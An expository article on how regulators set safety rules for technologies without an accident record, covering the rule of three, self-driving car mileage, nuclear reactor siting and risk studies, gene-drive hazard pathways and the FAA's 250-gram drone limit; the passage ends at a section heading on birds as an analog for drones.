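# Setting Safety Rules for Technologies That Have No Accident Record

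## Why rules usually depend on past accidents, and what is missing without them

Governments use safety regulation to limit how much harm a technology may do to the people who use it or live near it. Most of this regulation responds to past accidents. Investigators study a crash, a poisoning or an explosion, officials record it with the earlier ones, and the regulator writes a rule against whatever keeps going wrong. A technology's accident record is the data collected this way on how often it has caused harm, how badly and why.

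Some technologies reach regulators before they have an accident record. Aviation authorities wrote rules for small drones when there had been hardly any collisions. Rocket companies need a license before a new rocket's first flight. Governments have argued for years about gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through wild populations) and about dimming sunlight to cool the Earth, without a large trial of either. Since the early 2020s they have had the same problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A regulator in this position can wait for accidents or look for a substitute for the missing record. Knowing what the record would have supplied helps the regulator judge a substitute.

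### What an accident record gives a regulator

Road accidents in the United States are about as well recorded as those of any technology. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, starts from the 2013 figures of 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The miles measure exposure, which is how much people used the technology, and form the denominator of the rate. Regulators can use such rates to compare risks. Motorcycles, at about 23 deaths per 100 million miles, are some 20 times as deadly per mile as road traffic as a whole.

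The record also includes possible causes. Alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. Kalra and Paddock warn that a factor present in a crash did not necessarily cause it, but a road agency can still use the figures to decide where to look first. Because the record is updated every year, the agency can also check whether its measures worked. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock cite research that attributes much of the fall to better vehicle design.

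Accidents also build political support for rules. In 1937 a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans because its maker used a poisonous solvent. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Pollution control has usually moved more slowly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes advocates of regulation failing once or twice and then winning as the number of cars or factories grows and the damage gets harder to dispute.

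Even this record is incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures may miss 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes. But a regulator with no record at all doesn't know how often accidents happen or what causes them, can't check whether a rule works, and lacks much of the public support for having one.

### Why zero accidents is weak evidence

A developer with a clean history will naturally offer it as proof of safety. How much it proves is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that every flight of a new aircraft has the same unknown probability *p* of failing, and that the outcome of one flight has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now look for the largest *p* at which a clean run of that length would still have a 5 percent chance of happening:

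(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. For 100 flights without failure, the bound is 3 percent (2.95 percent without the approximation). An airport with 1,000 departures a day would average 30 failures a day at that rate. The table gives the chance of 100 flights without a failure at several true failure rates.

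| True failure rate per flight | Chance of 100 flights without failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |

An aircraft that fails on average once in every 100 flights has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

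The rule became known through medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and sometimes no complications. A more serious example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke up in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, count those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. Counting all 24 earlier flights of the shuttle fleet only lowers that limit to about 12 percent.

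The bound is a worst case, though, and a poor estimate of the true rate. The shuttle program ended with two losses in 135 flights, or 1.5 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to the rule partly because this pessimism compounds when an analyst multiplies several such bounds, as in a chain of events that must all go wrong. The result is then far more cautious than the 5 percent label suggests.

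A worse problem for new technologies is that the rule holds only under the conditions in O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, which are independent trials with a constant probability. Engineers redesign a prototype between flights, and test crews pick calm days and empty fields. A hundred successful flights over farmland may therefore provide very little evidence about how the next one will go over a city.

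### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles the cars would need to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. By the rule of three, the answer is 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

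That is the easy case, because it assumes the fleet never kills anyone. If deaths do occur, estimating the death rate to within 20 percent of its true value requires observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars really are 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test to show this with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. For an improvement of only 5 percent, it would take 215 billion miles.

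These totals depend heavily on what one counts. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles with no injuries would match the human injury rate, and the 100 cars could drive that in two months. Large improvements also take fewer miles to demonstrate. If the death rate were halved, the requirement under RAND's formula would drop to roughly 1.1 billion miles.

In 2016 Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver and was adding about 50 million a quarter. That total was just short of the 275 million that RAND calculated for a fleet with no deaths. The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about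 3 crashes instead of 58. Outside researchers also found a gap for crashes in general, though a smaller one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives their figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. To make the comparison fair, they first had to decide which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 driverless crashes on public roads qualified, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the study.

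Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few to measure an improvement with any confidence. The limited evidence available came from carrying paying passengers, after regulators had already allowed the cars on the road. Kalra and Paddock had predicted that test driving could not establish whether the cars were safe before release, so regulators would need other kinds of evidence and would still be uncertain afterward.

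### The Collingridge dilemma

Letting people use a technology until it has an accident record, and correcting it then, often fails. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained why in *The social control of technology* (1980). In a line quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are plain, businesses, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, so he recommended keeping decisions easy to reverse.

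*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that past experience contradicts a literal reading of the dilemma, under which all control of technology would be hopeless. New machines often cause harm through old mechanisms. Their exhaust, waste and energy use follow known physics and chemistry, so a regulator can predict a good deal before the first accident. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to predict, but a small number of expert operators run them, and engineers can build in several layers of backup. According to the article, control is weakest where the mechanism of harm is new, where the danger depends on how people and governments react, or where the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability with many uses.

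The article warns that regulation can lag and then catch up successfully only if the damage can still be corrected later. Where a system can collapse or a change is irreversible, correction may come too late.

### Two default positions

When the evidence doesn't show whether something is safe, the outcome depends on the regulator's default. One default is precautionary and forbids the activity until someone shows that it is safe. American drug law has worked this way since 1938. Defenders of this approach argue that the developer should carry the burden of proof because it knows most about the product and stands to profit from it. They also argue that a society can recover from a delay more easily than from a catastrophe. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are often delayed and spread over everyone. Without a firm default, the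 people who expect to gain will press for an optimistic reading of every uncertainty.

The permissive default is to allow an activity until someone shows that it does harm. Most consumer goods and nearly all software reach the public this way. Supporters argue that people adopt new technologies mainly because they are useful, and that early fears are often wrong. Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people die in preventable crashes during each year spent proving it. Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, cites a later RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. There is a similar dispute in AI policy over how much evidence of harm a government should have before it acts.

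A permissive default risks letting through a dangerous technology that looked safe, while a precautionary one risks keeping out a safe technology whose safety could not be proven. Statistics cannot settle which default to use when there has been little exposure. Kalra and Paddock's test assumes that self-driving cars are no safer than human drivers and asks how many miles it would take to overturn that assumption. A few million miles would not be enough, nor would they overturn the opposite assumption. A strict demand for statistical proof before release therefore amounts to a ban on any technology whose worst failures are rare. The permissive default is hardest to justify where the first failure could be permanent.

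### Four technologies without a record

When the United States wrote its first general rules for small drones (remotely piloted aircraft under 55 pounds) in 2016, it had almost no confirmed collisions with crewed aircraft to study. It also had no reliable count of flights, so it could not calculate an accident rate.

**Orbital launch** means using a rocket to accelerate a satellite or spacecraft to nearly 8 kilometers per second, fast enough to circle the Earth without falling back. Rockets fail fairly often, so there is plenty of data on failures in general but very little on harm to bystanders. A new design also has no flight record of its own.

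A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than half of an animal's offspring, while an ordinary gene passes to about half. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. When scientists began writing safety rules, they had results from cages and laboratories, but no gene drive had been released in the wild.

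**Stratospheric aerosol injection** means releasing reflective particles about 20 kilometers up to cool the Earth. Large volcanic eruptions cool it in a similar way for a year or two. Nobody has deliberately done this on a scale that would measurably change the climate, and there is no second Earth to use as a control.

Drones and rockets are new machines, but they hurt people in familiar ways, by falling on them or running into them. Gene drives and stratospheric particles act through ecosystems and the atmosphere, where the chain from cause to harm is longer and much less certain. A gene drive might also be impossible to recall.

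### The order of the decisions

For all four, a regulator faces roughly the same sequence of decisions. It first lists the ways the technology could do harm, because nobody can look for evidence about a danger that nobody has thought of. It then looks for evidence on each one from similar hazards, related machines or tests. Next it must decide how much risk is acceptable, which depends on values as much as data. If the evidence does not show that the risk is acceptable, the regulator can pause the activity or permit it in stages, each small enough that a mistake would be survivable. Afterward, it has to monitor the results and revise the rule, preferably on a schedule set in the rule from the start.

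## Listing the ways a new technology could cause harm

Nuclear engineers and, much later, geneticists have had to describe accidents that nobody had yet seen. The engineers used the worst accident they found believable to work out how far from a reactor people should live. The geneticists started with what they wanted to protect and wrote out each chain of events that could damage it.

### The maximum credible accident

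In the 1950s and early 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to approve sites for nuclear power plants with very little operating experience. It could not calculate how likely a serious accident was, and it often had to judge a site before the builder had settled the details of the reactor. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), better known as TID-14844, describes how the AEC dealt with this. Engineers considered the accidents they could foresee at a plant and picked one at least as dangerous as any other believable accident during the plant's lifetime, which they called the maximum credible accident.

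For a water-cooled reactor, the worst accident considered credible was usually a complete break in a large coolant pipe. The water flashes into steam and escapes. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and if the emergency cooling fails, the fuel melts. Radioactive gases and particles then fill the containment building, a sealed shell around the reactor, and slowly leak out.

Under the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), an applicant had to turn this accident into three distances:

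- The exclusion area had to be so large that a person at its edge for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose.)
- The low population zone had to be so large that a person at its outer edge would stay within the same limits while the whole radioactive cloud passed.
- The nearest population center had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the edge of the low population zone.

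The 25 rem figure came from the emergency dose that radiation workers could receive once in a lifetime. DiNunno and colleagues warned against reading it as an acceptable dose for the public.

To get from the accident to a distance, they assumed that the fuel releases all of its noble gases, half of its iodine and 1 percent of its solids into the building. Half of that iodine sticks to surfaces. The building leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day, and a light wind carries the leak steadily in one direction in weather that hardly disperses it. On these assumptions a person 10 kilometers downwind gets a thyroid dose of about 0.61 rem for each megawatt of heat the reactor produces. For a reactor of 1,500 megawatts that comes to about 920 rem, three times the limit. The dose falls with distance raised to the power 1.5, so meeting the limit takes about 2.1 times the distance, or 21 kilometers.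 This is close to the 13.3 miles in the published table, part of which reads:

| Reactor power (megawatts of heat) | Exclusion area (miles) | Low population zone (miles) | Population center (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 1,500 | 0.88 | 13.3 | 17.7 |

Most of the assumptions were pessimistic. For example, the calculation left out water sprays and filters, which could have cut the airborne iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000. But it also assumed that the containment building would stay intact. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that the consequences would be "many orders of magnitude" worse if the building failed at the start.

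They also meant the method to give distances in line with existing practice. When they tried it on 15 reactors that companies had already proposed or received permission to build, 13 were at least as far from a population center as the method required. The method therefore agreed with the AEC's earlier judgments, but those judgments were not based on an accident record either.

### Estimating a severe release

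The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) already had an estimate of what could happen if containment failed. Brookhaven National Laboratory had studied the question in 1957 for Congress, which was drafting a nuclear liability law. The resulting AEC report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), covered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat that lost its coolant, its emergency cooling and its containment. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the upper estimates as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

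The probability was much harder to estimate. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a history by the US nuclear regulator's historian, recounts that the AEC polled experts and arrived at roughly one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC conceded that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

In 1964 Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to update its estimate of the worst reactor accident. Reactors had grown larger, and the new estimate was about 45,000 deaths. The AEC hoped that a calculated probability would put this number in perspective, so it hired a contractor. Using limited operating data, the contractor concluded that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years. A second method gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The two results differed by a factor of at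 least 200,000. AEC staff judged them useless, and the agency did not release the update until 1973, when the threat of a lawsuit forced it to.

By then the AEC could no longer set severe accidents aside. In 1966 its advisers had realized that the melted core of a large reactor might break through the containment building. The definition of the maximum credible accident had depended on that building holding. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that the industry now had to admit a severe accident was possible and argue that it was extremely improbable. To make that argument, the industry needed a believable estimate of the probability.

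### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study of reactor accidents. The *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, appeared as a draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975. His team used two kinds of diagram to trace many possible accidents instead of one worst case.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could happen next, branching at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile program.

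Here is a small example with invented numbers. A large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both run on the same power supply. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the power supply 1 time in 1,000. The fault tree for the cooling system is:

```
Emergency cooling fails
└─ if EITHER of these happens:
   ├─ the power supply fails (0.001)
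   └─ BOTH pumps fail:
      ├─ pump A fails (0.01)
      └─ pump B fails (0.01)
```

When two events must both happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). When either event is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities (0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011), which is nearly exact when they are small. The sum goes into the event tree. Suppose also that a melted core breaks the containment 1 time in 10.

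| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9989 | about 1 in 1,000 reactor-years |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.9 | about 1 in 1 million |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 | about 1 in 9 million |

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. A single cause, such as the same faulty repair, can disable both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one pump failure in ten happens this way, the chance of losing both pumps rises from 1 in 10,000 to slightly over 1 in 1,000, and the chance of losing the cooling system nearly doubles.

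Rasmussen's team did this for two real reactors, borrowing failure rates from other industries when there was too little nuclear data. AEC officials expected the study to confirm that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million. According to Wellock, the draft estimated it at one in 17,000, almost 60 times as likely. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and relatively little came from the large pipe break that planners had focused on.

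The public instead mostly heard a comparison from a summary published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as safety regulator. In it, the NRC stated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, leaving out later cancers, and set well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, beside very uncertain ones.

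### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a panel with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to examine it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had given its estimate of one in 17,000 an uncertainty of a factor of five, or a range from one in 3,400 to one in 85,000. The panel thought this factor was too small but did not have time to work out a better one.

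One reason was that the team had in places derived a whole probability distribution from a few data points. The team also had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. It had extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without widening the uncertainty, although many of the 98 lacked a device that made one type of meltdown ten times less likely. The calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts could not review them properly.

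Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry analysis, defended the study's central estimate as probably 12 times too pessimistic but found its error range too narrow by a factor of 13. Operating experience could not settle the matter because, by the rule of three, confirming a meltdown rate below one in 17,000 per reactor-year takes about 51,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, and the panel had several hundred.

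Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Even with poor data, a tree shows which failures lead to an accident and which of them deserve attention first. One panel member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. The panel also complained that the NRC had done too little about the study's most useful finding, the importance of small leaks and human error.

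### What the large pipe break hid

On March 28, 1979, six months after the review, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

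The commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures, and the way regulators and companies had planned for accidents. These planners had studied the break of a huge pipe in great detail and assumed that if a plant could survive it, smaller breaks were not a concern. But a large break develops so fast that the equipment has to respond automatically, while a small leak can go on for hours and leave the decisions to people. The planners had mostly left operators out of their analysis, which they considered cautious because they expected operators only to make things better.

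The same habit affected the plant's license. The company and the NRC had agreed that after a large break, hydrogen would not build up significantly in the containment building for weeks. The President's Commission found that the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island produced a significant amount within 10 hours, and that nobody was ready for it.

The invented example above shows how much a missing branch can matter. Suppose small leaks are ten times as common as large breaks, and operators wrongly turn off the cooling in 1 leak out of 100. Small leaks then lead to a core melt once in 10,000 reactor-years, about 90 times as often as large breaks do.

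Commission member Thomas Pigford thought this criticism went too far. In *Supplemental view by Thomas H. Pigford*, he agreed that small leaks needed more attention but pointed out that engineers had known about such accidents, analyzed them and predicted them. WASH-1400 had included them, and an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned of the operators' mistake 13 months before the accident, after a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977. But the people who wrote licenses and trained operators were still using the older list of accidents.

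### Problem formulation for gene-drive mosquitoes

Biologists assessing gene drives in mosquitoes use a procedure called problem formulation. They first choose what to protect, then write out every plausible chain of events that could harm it. For the important steps in each chain, they state a risk hypothesis, usually that the step will not happen or will do no more harm than ordinary mosquitoes do. Finally, they plan how to test each hypothesis with experiments, computer models or published research. Every step in a chain has to happen for the harm to occur, so a chain is no more likely than its least likely step, and ruling out one step rules out the whole chain.

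*Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* (Connolly, Mumford and colleagues, 2021) lists ways that a gene-drive mosquito meant to reduce malaria in West Africa could cause harm. The mosquito carries a gene that cuts a matching site on the partner chromosome. When the cell repairs the cut, it copies the gene across, so most offspring inherit it. Females with one copy can usually breed and bite, but those with two are sterile and do not bite, so the population should shrink as the gene spreads. The paper's release scenario comes from a computer simulation in which scientists release 5,000 males a year for six years in 1 percent of the region's settlements.

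They started with eight broad kinds of harm and divided them into 46 pathways:

| What to protect | Pathways | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity | 8 | The gene gets into another species and suppresses it |
| Water quality | 2 | Dead larvae foul drinking water |
| Human health | 20 | Another disease-carrying insect takes the mosquito's place |
| Animal health | 16 | Livestock lose immunity while disease is rare, and then it returns |

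Of the 46 pathways, 26 end in more disease among people or animals. Many of the pathways for people are nearly identical to ones for livestock, so the list contains fewer than 46 separate dangers.

The biodiversity example in the table shows how a pathway works. Mating is the obvious way for the gene to reach another species. Connolly and colleagues ruled it out because the mosquito's nearest relative outside its own group separated from it about 9 million years ago, and nobody has observed genes passing between them. That leaves a longer route:

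1. The gene spreads through the mosquito population.
2. A virus or bacterium picks it up.
3. The microbe infects a species that people value and carries the gene into cells that produce eggs or sperm.
4. The gene inserts itself at the right place in that species' DNA and works there.
5. Offspring inherit it, and the population falls.

They wrote four hypotheses to test this route. The first is that the gene will not move to another species within about 10 years, the expected length of the program. Published research on how often DNA of this length moves between species can help test this. The second is that the gene will not land in the right place by chance. The target is 23 DNA letters long and the mosquito's genome is about 278 million, so a random insertion into a genome of that size would hit the target about once in 12 million times. However, if the cutting machinery works in the new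 species even briefly, the gene could insert itself at the target without luck. The third hypothesis is that the machinery will not work there.

The fourth is that the other species does not have the target sequence. This is probably the best place to break the chain. Without the target, the gene cannot copy itself from one chromosome to the other and loses the advantage that makes it spread. Scientists can check for the target before any release by searching genome databases, though only for species with sequenced genomes.

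The exercise produces a plan for later laboratory work and field tests to find out how likely each pathway is, but it does not estimate those probabilities itself. Some of its conclusions also depend on definitions. The mosquito belongs to a group of nine closely related species that can pass genes to one another. Connolly and colleagues count all nine as targets, so suppressing any of them would not count as harm to a non-target species, even though some rarely bite people and transmit little malaria.

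### Missing entries and interested authors

No list of this kind can be complete. Lewis and colleagues called completeness conceptually impossible for event trees and fault trees, and asked only for reasonable assurance that the missing accidents add little to the total risk. Some of them thought omissions would raise the risk estimate by a small factor at most, because nobody had found an important new accident sequence in the three years since Rasmussen's team published its study. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The panel was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes mattered as little as Rasmussen's team had concluded.

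A long list of harms can look more complete than it is. Participants in earlier workshops in Africa on gene-drive mosquitoes agreed on six broad pathways to harm. Connolly and colleagues listed 46, partly because they divided harms more finely. They left out social, economic and legal harms, including disputes over mosquitoes that cross borders, on the grounds that other kinds of assessment should cover them. A government that treated the 46 as the full list of objections would miss those harms.

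The people who know a new technology well enough to list its dangers are often the people developing it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. When discussing estimates of the consequences of accidents, James Ramey, one of its commissioners, said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He also had the study compare nuclear risks with everyday ones, and that comparison became its misleading summary. In the gene-drive case, Connolly and colleagues call the African partners of Target Malaria, the nonprofit consortium developing the mosquito, research colleagues.

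A list can be useful despite such ties. Rasmussen's team worked for an agency that wanted reassurance, yet it reported a meltdown rate far higher than the agency expected. The agency's interests distorted the public summary more than they distorted the analysis. They also affected what was published, as the unpublished update of WASH-740 shows.

Independent reviewers can correct some of this. The Lewis panel did, and its chairman reported that the NRC's commissioners had never tried to influence it. But the panel still had ties to the agency. One member, Budnitz, became a senior official there in 1978, the year the panel reported, according to a biography published by the NRC. For the gene-drive list, 14 outside experts reviewed the pathways, and the choice of what to protect drew on the African workshops. Workshop participants had a day of background teaching, two days of presentations and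 one day of group work, according to *Problem formulation for gene drive mosquitoes designed to reduce malaria transmission*. These steps are useful, but people who learn about a technology from its specialists and then comment on a draft are less likely to find a missing danger than a separate team told to write its own list.

Moving regulation to a separate agency is not enough either. Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1974 by creating the NRC, but five years later the President's Commission found the agency so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected overall safety.

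The other common reply is to make updates mandatory. Lewis and colleagues wanted new failure data to enter the calculations in a "formal and continuing manner", with fresh analysis whenever the data justified it. Without this requirement, a first guess can stay in use for decades. NRC guides were still based on TID-14844's assumptions about how much radioactive material escapes from melted fuel when *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (Soffer, Burson and colleagues, 1995) revisited them, 33 years after TID-14844.

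Updating a list of hazards after an unlisted accident is too late to prevent that accident. Nuclear regulators had some protection against unlisted accidents, because distance and a containment building help whatever the cause. DiNunno and colleagues added the population center distance partly because they could conceive of accidents worse than the maximum credible one. At Three Mile Island, the containment building was designed for a large pipe break, but it also kept in most of the radioactive material from a small leak. A self-spreading gene drive has no such barrier once it is in the wild, so an unlisted danger would be much harder to contain.

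## Borrowing evidence from a similar hazard: small drones

A small drone can fall on someone or hit an aircraft with people aboard. In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, had no useful accident record for either danger. It did have data on analog hazards, which are better-known dangers that resemble a new one in some respects and whose data a regulator borrows to judge it. Examples include birds that hit aircraft and metal fragments that fall from broken-up missiles. Over the next few years the FAA and its critics used both sets of data. The missile data led to overestimates of the harm a falling drone does to a person, and the bird data led to underestimates of the damage a drone does to an aircraft.

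### The 250-gram limit

By the autumn of 2015 Americans were buying drones in large numbers, and the government decided that owners should register them, so that investigators could trace a drone to the person responsible. The FAA asked a task force which drones were harmless enough to exempt. Its 25 members included drone makers, retailers such as Walmart, and pilots' associations, and they met for three days. The exemption they proposed in the UAS Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) covered any drone weighing 250 grams (0.55 pounds) or less. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, the official name for a drone and its controls.)

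The task force had no data on what a drone does to an engine, a propeller or a rotor, so it left aircraft out of the calculation and considered only a drone falling on someone. It took its measure of lethality from a British Ministry of Defence study, which it found in a 2012 report by the research organization MITRE. By that measure, an object carrying 80 joules has a 30 percent chance of killing a person it hits on the head. The figure already came from a similar hazard, since the British study dealt with debris from accidental explosions.

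To turn an energy into a weight, the task force worked out how fast a drone falls. A falling object speeds up until air resistance equals its weight, which happens when

*m* × *g* = ½ × *ρ* × *S* × *C* × *V*²

Here *m* is the drone's mass, *V* its speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 meters per second squared). The density of air, *ρ*, is 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter. The task force assumed that the drone measures 10 by 20 centimeters, so its area *S* is 0.02 square meters, and that its drag coefficient *C* is 0.3. The energy on impact is ½ × *m* × *V*², and combining the two equations gives

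energy = *m*² × *g* / (*ρ* × *S* × *C*)

At 80 joules, the mass is 0.245 kilograms, or roughly 250 grams, and the speed is about 25 meters per second (57 miles per hour). Because energy rises with the square of the mass, an error in the lethal energy has a fairly small effect on the limit. If the lethal energy were 160 joules, the limit would be about 350 grams.

The task force then estimated how often a 250-gram drone would kill someone, using these inputs:

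| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Average flying time between failures | 100 hours |
| People on the ground | 10,000 per square mile (0.0039 per square meter) |
| Area of the drone | 0.02 square meters |
| Share of people outdoors and unprotected | 20% |
| Chance that a hit kills | 30% |

Multiplying the last four and dividing by the first gives

0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour

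or one death in about 21 million hours. For comparison, the task force put the acceptable risk for airlines at around 10⁻⁹ and the actual risk in general aviation, which is mostly private flying in light aircraft, at around 5 × 10⁻⁵. The drone's risk was about 50 times the airline figure and a thousandth of the general aviation figure, which the task force considered reasonably acceptable.

Some of the inputs were cautious. The population density is that of a crowded city, although drone pilots were not allowed to fly over bystanders. But the formula also understates the risk in one way. The size of the person cancels out, so the formula counts a hit only if the center of someone's head is directly beneath the drone. A head covers about 0.03 square meters seen from above, and a drone that clips its edge still hits it. Allowing for this makes a hit about five times as likely and raises the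 estimate to one death in roughly 4 million hours, which is still far below the general aviation figure.

A larger problem is that the comparison with general aviation does almost nothing to justify the 250-gram limit, which came from the choice of 80 joules. If the drone were heavy enough to kill everyone it hit, the 30 percent would become 100 percent, and the risk under the task force's formula would rise to one death in 6.4 million hours, still 320 times lower than in general aviation. A much heavier drone would therefore have passed the same test. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, pointed out that the task force gave no risk figures for drones of other weights.

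Several members were unhappy with the 250-gram limit. Some thought it was so low that it would cover toys and make people take registration less seriously, and others wanted no exemption at all. Other countries were using or considering limits of 1 or 2 kilograms. Some members asked why a drone should ever have to be safer than general aviation. They all agreed that the limit was for registration only, and that the FAA should not use it for operating rules unless safety concerns required it.

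The FAA adopted the limit in December 2015. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) reused it in a rule that lets drones of up to 0.55 pounds fly over people without an injury test. When commenters objected, the FAA replied that a second advisory committee had considered the task force's warning and recommended the weight anyway. The FAA also liked that a pilot could check the limit by weighing the drone, which is a reasonable advantage but has no bearing on whether the original estimate was right.

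### Part 107

In June 2016 the FAA issued its first general rules for small drones, known as Part 107 after their place in the federal regulations. Their main limits were:

- The drone weighs less than 55 pounds.
- It flies no higher than 400 feet above the ground, except close to a tall structure, and no faster than 100 miles per hour.
- The pilot or an observer keeps it in sight, and flies only in daylight or twilight.
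- It does not fly over people outside the operation, unless they are under a roof or in a parked vehicle.
- It gives way to all other aircraft.
- The pilot has passed a written test.

The FAA could set these limits without knowing how often drones fail or what happens when one hits an airliner. The limits keep drones away from people and aircraft, much as the Atomic Energy Commission kept reactors away from towns. But they also ruled out a lot of useful flying, such as filming crowds for the news and making deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. To relax the limits, the FAA needed to know how dangerous a drone was when it hit something, so the choice of analog started to matter.

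### Birds as a stand-in for drones

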